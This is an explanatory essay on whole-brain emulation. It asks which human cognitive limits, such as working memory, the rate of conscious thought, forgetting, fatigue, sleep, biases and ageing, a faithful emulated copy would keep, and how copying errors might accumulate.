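# Would an Uploaded Mind Inherit the Limits of the Human Brain?

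## What is a brain emulation, and where do a mind's limits come from?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces one particular brain, part by part, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing often calls this an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson shortens "emulation" to "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated in its May 2026 statement *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that doing so is a few decades away.

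These parts are mostly nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive together, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a longer fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths, which is a large part of how brains store long-term memories. A connectome is the full map of which neurons connect to which. A human connectome would cover about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

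People forget, tire, cling to old opinions and can attend to only a few things at once. Some of these limits come from having a brain made of living cells, while others come from how the brain works and would presumably persist in anything that worked the same way.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation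 would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there was none.

The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, and they also give it a mathematical form. Write x(t) for the state of the brain at time t, I for its input and O for its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that turns one state into the next and g the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A program with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes programs in which a clever G makes up for a wrong F.

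No copy of a brain could meet this standard if it were applied strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge completely. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that brains are noisy anyway, so if a copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, nobody could tell its behaviour from something the original might have done. A copy can therefore be faithful without saying exactly what the person would have said.

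Matching an animal's behaviour is weak evidence that a model has copied what causes that behaviour in the animal. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of the virtual insect. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, researchers showed that a network with a roundworm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

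### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a model, and running the model.

Every scanning method now in prospect destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope, or they swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. For instance, "silent" synapses lack a receptor they need to pass a signal, but they look like working ones in the images. A scan also loses whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose its memory of the time just before the scan, but probably not much more, since people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have been revived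 and were still themselves.

Interpretation starts with software that traces each neuron through the stack of images and finds its synapses. The harder step is estimating what the images do not show directly, such as how easily a given cell fires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was the least understood problem of all. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use recordings from living neurons as well, because many possible settings fit the same wiring diagram. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, argues in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with structure and neglected system identification. System identification means working out the rules of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs.

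The forward dynamics describe how a neuron in a given state responds to input over milliseconds to seconds, and biophysicists have tested these equations for decades. The update rules describe how synapses and neurons change with experience over minutes to years. They are much less certain, partly because the microscopes that resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch synapses change in a living brain. A program with the forward dynamics but no long-term update rules is a frozen emulation. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare such a mind to a severely confused patient with amnesia.

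The model also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings to sense. In experiments, people deprived of sensation show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

Brain emulation does not require a theory of how the brain produces thought. The builders need a database of the brain's parts, the local rules by which those parts affect each other, and enough understanding to know which data matter. The rest should emerge when the program runs, as it does in the brain. This is the method's great attraction, but it also raises the question of inherited limits, because engineers who copy a mechanism they do not understand cannot keep its strengths and remove its weaknesses.

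### How much detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapt an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, another workshop participant. Levels 1 to 3 describe whole brain regions, or populations of neurons by their average activity. The scale continues below those levels as follows.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes, with changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each neuron |
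| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well |
| 7–9 | Gene expression, and the amounts, states and positions of proteins |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum interactions |

The simplest model at level 4 is a point neuron, which has no shape. Its voltage u follows a single equation,

C du/dt = −(u − u₀)/R + I,

so that incoming current I pushes the voltage up while a leak draws it back towards the resting value u₀. (C and R are the cell membrane's capacitance and resistance.) When u crosses a threshold the neuron spikes and the voltage resets.

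Real dendrites collect current, but stretches of them also combine inputs nonlinearly, so parts of one neuron can act as small networks. A multi-compartment model captures some of this by dividing the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, that influence their neighbours. Two to five segments may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular simulation to supply numbers for coarser models but never to run a brain directly.

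Emulating a brain at any level above atoms works only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is not sensitive to small-scale details. Lasers have this property, so one can predict their light without following every atom, but turbulent fluids do not. When the organisers informally polled the 2007 workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6, while two thought that some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's later book, records the physicist Richard Jones's objection that an emulation would have to go down to molecules and is therefore infeasible. Preservationists, who store brains in the hope of revival, also disagree among themselves. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), most people in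 that field would keep as much molecular structure as possible, because they cannot tell which of it will matter.

A poll of workshop guests is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues are surely right that only experiments can settle the question. In the meantime, Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, proposes a working minimum for a faithful emulation that includes a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, multi-compartment cells, interacting chemical signals with feedback, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

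### What the question takes for granted

To ask what an emulation would be like, we have to assume that a computer can compute the brain processes that matter. In Sandberg and Bostrom's version of this assumption, either brain activity is computable or the uncomputable part makes no relevant difference to behaviour. Most computational neuroscience relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Even if it is true, the computation could take too much time or hardware to be practical.

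*The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* summarises an essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation. If he is right, an emulation might talk exactly like its original and experience nothing. Philosophers also disagree about whether a conscious copy would be the same person or a very similar one.

We can ask how well the copy performs without settling either dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom separate these questions in their success criteria. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills and responds as that brain would, while a "social role-fit emulation" can take over a human job. They list having experiences and being the same person as further criteria, but don't examine them. MIRI framed its questions to Koene around the job criterion to avoid these disputes.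 An employer could measure how quickly a copy works, how much it forgets and whether it can learn a new trade.

### Where the limits come from

Some limits come from the substrate, the physical material a mind runs on. Neurons die, and the adult cortex hardly replaces them. The skull limits how much tissue the brain can contain. A signal on a fast axon travels at about 100 metres per second and takes roughly a millisecond to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

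Other limits come from the architecture, meaning the parts of a system that are hard to change without changing the rest. In the brain these include the large-scale wiring, the rules by which synapses learn, and whatever mechanism restricts attention to a few things at a time. Content is what one can add or remove while leaving the rest alone, such as a skill, a habit or a mistaken belief. The boundary between the two is blurry, because a habit kept for fifty years may involve so much of the wiring that it is nearly as hard to change as architecture.

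An emulation would also have limits that no human has, because its hardware was not designed for brains. Synapses both store and process information, but ordinary chips keep memory and processor apart. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that large brain models spend most of their time moving data between the two. The most complete human-scale simulation, though much simplified, ran at about 1/120th the speed of a living brain.

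In the equations given earlier, content is in the state x, and architecture is mostly in the rule f and the wiring on which f operates. The substrate is whatever carries out f, and an emulation aims to replace only the substrate. A faithful copy therefore keeps every limit produced by the dynamics it copies, but can lose limits produced only by the old material.

The delays caused by slow axons are part of the brain's dynamics as well as a defect of its material. Many synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds, so an engineer who set every delay to zero would change what the mind learned. She could safely run the whole program faster, because each delay would shrink in proportion to everything else. The copy would then think faster as measured by an outside clock, but would notice no difference itself.

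The level of detail matters too. For example, gene expression drives the brain's daily rhythm, but a level 5 model contains no genes. A copy at that level would have no daily rhythm of its own unless its builders added one. They would also have to find out what else had depended on the rhythm.

### Two ways to forget a phone number

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a seventy-year-old woman who still remembers, a little shakily, her childhood phone number. Her brain stores the number as a pattern of strengths across many synapses.

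In her living brain, the pattern can decay because neurons die and their synapses disappear with them. Point-neuron and multi-compartment models don't include cell death. Their equations describe voltages, currents and synaptic strengths, and a simulated neuron exists until someone deletes it. Her copy would lose no more of the number through cell death, though it would not recover what she had already lost by seventy. If the builders needed enough detail to include the chemistry by which cells age, they might copy cell death too, and would then have to find a way to switch it off.

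She can also forget the number without losing any cells. Whenever she learns something that involves the same synapses, the update rules strengthen some and weaken others, which degrades the old pattern. The copy runs the same update rules, so it forgets in the same way and, in its own subjective time, at the same pace. If it ran ten times faster than a biological brain, it would forget ten times sooner by an outside clock. Its operators could preserve the number by freezing the update rules, but then the copy couldn't learn anything new. They could instead restore an earlier backup, which would bring the number back but erase everything the copy had learned since.

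Some forgetting is harder to classify. Most synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny outgrowths of the dendrites. In adult brains some spines appear and vanish within hours or days, although most last for months. If this turnover is part of how the brain learns, the forgetting it causes belongs to the dynamics, and a faithful copy will have it too. If it is wear and repair in living tissue, a copy could do without it. A mixture seems likely, but only experiments on living synapses could determine the proportions.

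## Which human limits would a faithful copy keep?

The phone number example suggests a way to test any human limit, which is to find out what produces it and then check whether the emulation runs that process. This is often hard to do because psychologists can measure a limit precisely without knowing its cause.

### A handful of items in mind

Working memory holds information while a person uses it, such as a security code they have just read and are about to type. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, puts the real limit at three to five, about four on average, and argues that people reach seven by grouping items. He calls each group a chunk, a set of concepts with strong links to one another and weak links to whatever else is in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items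 to someone who doesn't know the acronyms, but four chunks to someone who does.

To count chunks, researchers have to stop people from forming new ones during the test. Cowan therefore relies on experiments that make grouping difficult. Some briefly show more items than anyone could rehearse, and others make people repeat a single word aloud while they memorise a list. He also looks for indirect signs of a limit. For example, people become markedly slower and less accurate once they have to hold more than four items, and they tend to recall long lists in clusters of about four.

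Cowan himself lists seven rivals to this account, including that memories fade with time however many there are, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that no special short-term store exists. Taatgen, in *Dispelling the magic*, objects that a theory of memory should explain the limit, not assume it. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, thinks that the limit applies to the links between items and their places. In his two experiments, people memorised word lists of varying length and were then tested on one word at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly giving another word from the same list. They hardly ever gave a word that had not been on it, so they still knew the words but had lost track of which went where.

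On all of these accounts, the limit comes from how the brain stores, links or attends to things. A faithful copy would do all of that in the same way, so it would have the same limit. Giving the computer more memory wouldn't help, because that wouldn't change the copied network.

The dispute would matter if a fast emulation had to listen to a human. Suppose someone reads a long number aloud to a copy that runs at a hundred times human speed. If items fade from memory with time, the copy will have to keep rehearsing the first digits during what feels like a very long wait for the last. If only the number of items matters, the wait alone won't make the copy forget any digits.

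### One task at a time

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They give a person a task and count only the differences in behaviour that affect the result. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

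The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so the paper also covers tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of study. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Other activities gave the following rates.

| Activity | Bits per second |
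|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of "about 10" bits per second therefore covers estimates from 5 to 50, and Zheng and Meister say the estimates for speech and fast reading are probably too high. This range hardly affects their main point, because the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

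The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times that including them would make the rate vastly higher, though he accepts the figure for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. The company assumes 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The result is surely too high as a measure of information, because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely in each sample, even though a knee's position is a good guide to its position a tenth of a second later. Sauerbrei is still right that the estimate leaves out the signals that control the body unconsciously, and that including them would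 raise it.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. Hitting a key harder doesn't remove any. The figure describes the rate of decisions and is a poor measure of how much work the brain does to reach them.

A third objection is that people may absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring adapted to a world with a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180, which takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, to learn. This reply is weaker than their others because it shows only that one summary statistic takes few bits to learn, and people may pick up many other things unconsciously.

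An emulation on better hardware might escape the human limit of about 10 bits per second if slow or noisy neurons caused it, but Zheng and Meister argue against this explanation. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit information at about that rate, and a fibre in the optic nerve can time its signals to within a millisecond. They attribute much of the limit to how the brain is organised. The senses process thousands of things in parallel, while deliberate thought goes one step at a time. When two tasks compete, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

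Nobody knows what stops people from thinking several thoughts at once, and Meister told Scientific American that it is a deep mystery. One suggestion is that the first brains steered simple animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. That might explain why the bottleneck evolved, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, since a realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 of them and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains.

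A copy would most likely keep the bottleneck, however fast it ran, because its builders can't locate the bottleneck and so couldn't widen it. But they could run two copies and give each its own task.

### Forgetting

The copy in the phone-number example would still forget as it learned. Extra storage probably wouldn't help, since running out of room doesn't seem to be why people forget. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store at most about 50 terabytes. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The 50-terabyte estimate is certainly too high, because many combinations of synapses would not make a working brain, but it is about ten thousand times what that person would take in.

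This all assumes that memories are stored in the synapses. Cook (2026) speculates in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that lasting memories depend instead on which genes a neuron transcribes. He points out that most spines in the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, are replaced about every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though metamorphosis dismantles the relevant synapses.

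If Cook is right, a scan of the synapses would miss much of a person's past, a worse problem than ordinary forgetting. But the standard view is still that synapses store memories, and Cook's idea has a serious difficulty, which he acknowledges in discussing similar proposals. It needs one mechanism to carry information from the synapses to the cell's interior and another to turn it back into spikes within the second or so it takes to remember something.

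### Fatigue and boredom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. An emulation could still tire, because its processor would be accurately calculating the successive states of a brain that tires.

An emulation has no muscles to ache unless somebody simulates them. It is less clear whether it would have mental fatigue. If mental fatigue comes from a substance that builds up or runs low in heavily used brain tissue, a model without that substance will lack the fatigue. If the brain produces fatigue by weighing effort against reward, as a signal to stop and do something else, that signal is part of the brain's dynamics and the copy will keep it. Boredom looks like the second kind, because it changes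 what people want to do even when they are physically well rested.

An emulation could avoid both fatigue and loss of motivation without any change to its design. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) describes Carl Shulman's proposal to save a copy while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state. The restored copy is as fresh as before but has no memory of the work. This suits work that comes in separate pieces, such as answering enquiries. It would not work for writing a novel unless each new copy first read what the last one wrote. The tired copy might also object to being deleted.

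Shulman's alternative is to edit the effects of fatigue and boredom out of the brain state, but the builders of a first emulation might not know which parts of the state to edit.

### Sleep

Sleep is the hardest limit to classify because it may have several functions. If it only clears away waste that brain cells produce during the day, an emulation could work through the night unharmed, since simulated cells produce no waste. But if sleep adjusts the synapses after a day's learning, an emulation with the brain's update rules needs that adjustment too.

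Several lines of evidence suggest that sleep adjusts synapses. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, neuroscientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, propose that waking experience strengthens synapses overall and that sleep scales them back, so that they don't saturate. In 2017 their group measured almost 7,000 synapses in the mouse cortex with an electron microscope. The area of contact between neurons was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after waking, although the largest synapses hardly changed. Size is only a proxy for strength, and the result can't show that scaling back synapses is the purpose of sleep. Studies of rats suggest that sleep also helps with learning. Cells in the hippocampus that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps, and rats learn mazes more slowly if experimenters interrupt the bursts of activity in which this replay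 happens.

The evidence that sleep clears waste is more contested. In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard's group reported that the space between cells in mouse brains grew by about 60 per cent during sleep and that waste cleared faster. In 2024 Nicholas Franks and colleagues at Imperial College London tracked a dye through mouse brains and found that clearance was slower during sleep and under anaesthetic. Even if Nedergaard is right, sleep could also adjust synapses.

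An emulation that learns would probably need sleep, or some procedure that serves the same function, but a frozen emulation might not, since it makes no lasting changes to its synapses.

An emulation could also need sleep without feeling sleepy, or the reverse. Cook notes that daily rhythms control between 5 and 20 per cent of the genes active in any given tissue. An emulation without genes might never feel sleepy, even as its synapses drifted further out of balance each day. Its operators would have to put it to sleep on a schedule, and model sleep well enough to restore that balance. A more detailed emulation might copy the chemistry of sleepiness and feel exhausted, whether or not sleep did it any good.

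Restoring a copy from a backup made that morning would undo the day's wear on its synapses, but it would also erase what the copy had learned that day. Restoring from backup could therefore replace sleep only for copies whose work didn't require them to remember the previous day.

### Biased reasoning

Sotala divides human biases into three groups. Some are shortcuts that save effort. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, such as how fast it has been growing so far. Others come from treating every mind as if it were human. A third group may have evolved because certain false beliefs bring social benefits. Someone who overestimates his prospects, for example, may find it easier to recruit allies.

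A faithful copy would have all three. Sotala cites evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computing capacity causes some of the trouble with the shortcuts. A faster computer wouldn't add that capacity, because it belongs to the brain's own network, and the copy has the same network. Extra speed would give the copy more time to check an intuitive answer before a deadline, but people can already correct many errors by thinking them through, and often don't bother.

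Copying can also make a bias harder to catch, because a thousand copies of one person are all likely to miss a mistake that someone on a committee of a thousand different people would notice.

### Ageing and death

Simulated neurons don't age as tissue does, but the copy starts with whatever damage the brain had when it was scanned. An emulation of someone with early dementia would keep their existing memory loss, although the disease would not progress unless the model included it. An emulation might also still lose flexibility through long experience, which is a different process from the ageing of cells.

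An emulation doesn't die of natural causes, but it can still end if its hardware fails, or if its owner deletes it or stops paying for electricity. Backups protect against accidents, but not against an owner who wants to delete the copy.

### Would the person come across at all?

These verdicts apply to a faithful copy, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that copying the brain's wiring would produce one. In *Everything and More* (2022), he first considers the body's role in thinking. Some philosophers hold that moving around is part of thinking, or even that a phone can be part of its owner's mind. Mandelbaum thinks these views pose only a small obstacle, because anyone who could reproduce a whole brain could also supply it with senses, movements and objects to handle.

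Mandelbaum's main argument is that a wiring diagram omits the brain's chemistry. It leaves out hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, and neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which alter how neurons respond. Neuromodulators can switch an entire circuit on or off, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can quickly make people calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the wiring at all. A copy made from the wiring diagram alone might therefore lack much of what makes someone energetic or patient, and Mandelbaum imagines a lively person whose copy is lethargic.

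Mandelbaum thinks this leaves believers in emulation with two options. They can say that the mind depends on processes finer than neurons and their connections, in which case copying it will take much more data than they had hoped. Or they can accept that consciousness depends on living tissue, so that no program has it. If they choose the second option, he suspects that the copy would lack more than consciousness. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and many philosophers think that a state counts as a belief only if it can combine with desires to produce action. A copy that felt nothing might therefore have no desires or beliefs, leaving its owners with a giant calculator that they didn't know how to motivate. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out this theory of consciousness, not that it is true.

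The best reply to the first part is to include the chemistry in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale has a level for neurotransmitter concentrations, which is far coarser than the level of single molecules. Some neuromodulators may be fairly easy to include because they spread widely. Zheng and Meister give the example of dopamine in the retina, where a change in its overall concentration adjusts processing across the whole visual field. Mandelbaum moves too quickly from saying that a copy needs more than a wiring diagram to saying that it may need every molecule. Measurement is still difficult, because builders would have to find out how each type of cell responds to each substance, and electron microscope images show very little of that.

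Another reply to Mandelbaum is that a desire changes what a person notices, learns and does, whatever it feels like. A program that reproduced those changes would do its work whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum could deny that it really wanted to, but its employer would see no difference. This reply would not reassure someone who hopes to survive as an upload, who should take Mandelbaum's argument more seriously.

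Mandelbaum's own evidence also suggests that the body matters more than he allows. The adrenal glands and sex organs release steroids that act on the brain, so an emulation needs substitutes for its glands as well as for its eyes and hands. Without substitute glands, it might lose the drive to do anything and so never get bored.

### What any program gets, and what needs redesign

Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four categories:

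- **Hardware:** faster thinking and more processing in parallel.
- **Self-improvement:** better algorithms, new mental modules and altered motives.
- **Co-operation:** copying, shared goals, better communication and the transfer of skills.
- **Freedom from human handicaps:** chiefly the biases described above.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that digital minds could have, five in hardware and five in software. The hardware advantages are faster components, faster internal signals, more components, more storage, and a group that includes reliability, lifespan and extra sensors. The software advantages are ease of editing, ease of copying, common goals among copies, shared memories, and new modules and algorithms. The list covers designed AI as well as emulations, and an emulation would get some of these advantages much more easily than others.

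An emulation could be copied, paused, backed up and restored because it is a program. The computer would have to store the emulation's state and load it again, but nobody would have to understand what the state means. These abilities alone would make an emulation an unusual worker. Sotala cites estimates that raising an American child costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child may need another decade before it does productive work. A copy of a trained engineer could start work as soon as there was a computer to run it on. An employer could also pause the copy between projects, and it would experience no time passing.

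Other advantages, such as sharing memories directly, depend on changing the copied mind. Bostrom observes that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a common format, and he says that first-generation emulations could not easily do so. Two copies of the same lawyer could split a long contract and read it in half the time, but they would then have to describe their halves to each other at the speed of ordinary conversation.

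It's also uncertain whether emulations would co-operate more closely than people do now. Sotala says they might not. Shulman thinks that a group of copies could become a "superorganism" if each accepted deletion as long as others survived. Some people might well come to think that way about their copies, but copying doesn't guarantee it.

New mental modules would need the most redesign. Sotala discusses a proposal for a "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives colour. No human brain contains one, so copying a brain would not produce it. Copying would not produce a larger working memory either. Bostrom says that digital hardware will make larger working memories possible for machine minds, and he may be right, but an emulation would first need different wiring.

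Changing an emulation's motives is risky even if its builders know how. Sotala gives the example of an upload that tries to relieve its distress about dying friends by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it might not want to be cured. He suggests testing changes on spare copies first, which is easy with software. But he also expects emulations to be harder to modify than AI designed to be understood.

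The table below shows whether a faithful copy would keep each limit, assuming the model includes the brain's learning rules and chemical signals but not the ageing of its cells.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Kept or lost |
|---|---|---|
| About four chunks in working memory | How the brain stores, links and attends to items | Kept |
| One demanding task at a time | Organisation of thought; mechanism unknown | Kept, but several copies can divide the work |
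| About 10 bits per second | Probably the same bottleneck | Kept, per second of the copy's own time |
| Forgetting through new learning | Update rules | Kept |
| Forgetting through cell death | Living tissue | Lost |
| Need for sleep | Probably synaptic upkeep, perhaps also waste clearance | Probably kept if the copy learns |
| Mental fatigue | Unsettled: tissue chemistry, or a signal to stop | Uncertain; restoring a rested copy avoids it |
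| Boredom | Motivation | Kept; restoring an earlier copy resets it |
| Reasoning biases | Mental shortcuts and social motives | Kept |
| Ageing of tissue and natural death | Living cells | Lost, though earlier damage remains |

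## How much copying error could an emulated mind survive?

Those verdicts apply to an accurate copy, and the first human emulations would surely contain mistakes. Software will attach some axons to the wrong cells, and builders will have to guess properties that the images don't show. The harm a mistake does depends on where it is. An error in the forward dynamics changes how the copy responds from one moment to the next, so testers would have a fair chance of noticing it on the first day. It might take months for an error in the update rules to show, because those rules determine how the copy changes with experience.

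### From milliseconds to weeks

The slower a change in the brain, the more complicated the chemistry behind it.

| Timescale | What changes | Main machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and spikes | Ion channels and receptors in the cell membrane |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | How strongly a synapse responds to a rapid series of spikes (short-term plasticity) | Calcium and the supply of neurotransmitter at the end of the axon |
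| Minutes to hours | The strength of existing synapses (long-term plasticity) | Chains of enzymes, which lead the cell to add or remove receptors |
| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist (structural plasticity) | Gene expression and the making of new proteins |

The first two rows belong to the forward dynamics, and a frozen emulation can include both. The last two are the update rules. Neuroscientists have equations for long-term plasticity that reproduce how synapses change when experimenters stimulate them in set patterns. Nobody knows whether these equations also hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. The equations also have no terms for hormones, stress or genetic differences, all of which affect how people learn.

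In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, the researcher known as davidad gives a standard argument for leaving slow chemistry out of the model. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still, and in that time a chemical can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else in fast thinking must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so a model needs the membranes and synapses but not, for instance, gene regulation.

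Davidad accepts this but adds a major requirement, that builders also measure the many kinds of protein in the membranes. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that this would hold up an emulation project, and about a 30 per cent chance that glia would. Glia are the brain's other main class of cell and work more slowly than neurons.

The argument is a good one for reactions, but it doesn't cover learning. A synapse can take an hour to change, which leaves plenty of time for molecules to travel and genes to switch on. An emulation built on the argument alone would be unable to learn.

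To get the update rules right, researchers need many observations of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, has changed some time after receiving known inputs. They could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then fix them chemically and measure their molecules. But fixing kills the cell, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment, and a fresh batch takes one to three months to mature. A simulation of the molecules would show the whole course of the change, but today's methods are very slow. A computing node takes about ten days to simulate ten seconds of one chain of enzymes in one dendritic spine.

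It's unclear whether a million such observations would be enough or even a hundred million would be too few. But most of the work wouldn't need to be repeated for each person, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their update rules.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a synapse should stay at a strength of 100 units, but a faulty update rule makes it 0.1 units stronger every day (these numbers are invented). The synapse is about 37 units too strong after one year and 365 units too strong after ten. If the fault instead moves the strength up or down by 0.1 units at random each day, most of the errors cancel. The typical error after n days is 0.1 × √n, or about 2 units after one year and 6 after ten. A small bias in the rules is therefore much more dangerous than random noise of the same size.

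Living brains also correct themselves to some extent. If some process removes 1 per cent of the deviation each day, the biased synapse stops drifting at 0.1/0.01 = 10 units, where the daily correction equals the daily error. Neurons do have processes of this general kind, usually called homeostatic plasticity. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) cites theory and experiments indicating that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep a target level of excitation.

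Homeostatic plasticity would help an emulation less than the invented example suggests. It stabilizes a neuron's level of activity, but a neuron can fire at its normal rate long after the pattern of synaptic strengths that stored a phone number has gone. It is also one of the update rules, so the builders might have got it wrong too.

Errors in the forward dynamics don't normally grow like this. A simulated neuron that is 2 per cent too excitable will still be so by the same amount next year. But in an emulation that learns, the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because many synapses change according to the exact timing of spikes. If a neuron regularly fires a few milliseconds early, some of its synapses will strengthen when they should weaken, even if the update rules are perfect.

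### Damage, drugs and sleepless nights

People who lose a large amount of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. This is the usual evidence that the forward dynamics tolerate error, but it is weaker than it looks because an injury leaves the surviving neurons working normally, whereas a modelling mistake would probably affect every neuron of a given type. Patients also recover partly by relearning, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

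General anaesthetics are a closer comparison. They act on ion channels across the whole brain without changing its wiring, and they can make a person unconscious in under a minute. So a brain may cope with damage in one place and still fail if the behaviour of all its neurons shifts slightly in the same direction.

The best available comparison for errors in the update rules is the effect of drugs, sleep loss and genetic variants. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair people's ability to form new memories. Sleep loss interferes with the chemistry that makes new memories last, including protein production. Even a change to a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, seems to measurably affect how people think.

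None of this normally makes anyone incoherent. By analogy, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly and recognise its friends, but learn more slowly, show less emotion or be more irritable than the original person. The person's family might notice a change like the one a new medication can cause.

This picture is plausible but may be too hopeful, because familiar drugs and common gene variants are a biased sample of the things that can go wrong with a brain. Regulators don't approve medicines that leave patients incoherent, and gene variants that severely damage the brain rarely spread. Modelling mistakes aren't filtered this way. Some might push a simulated brain into states that no living brain can reach, and nobody knows how it would behave in them.

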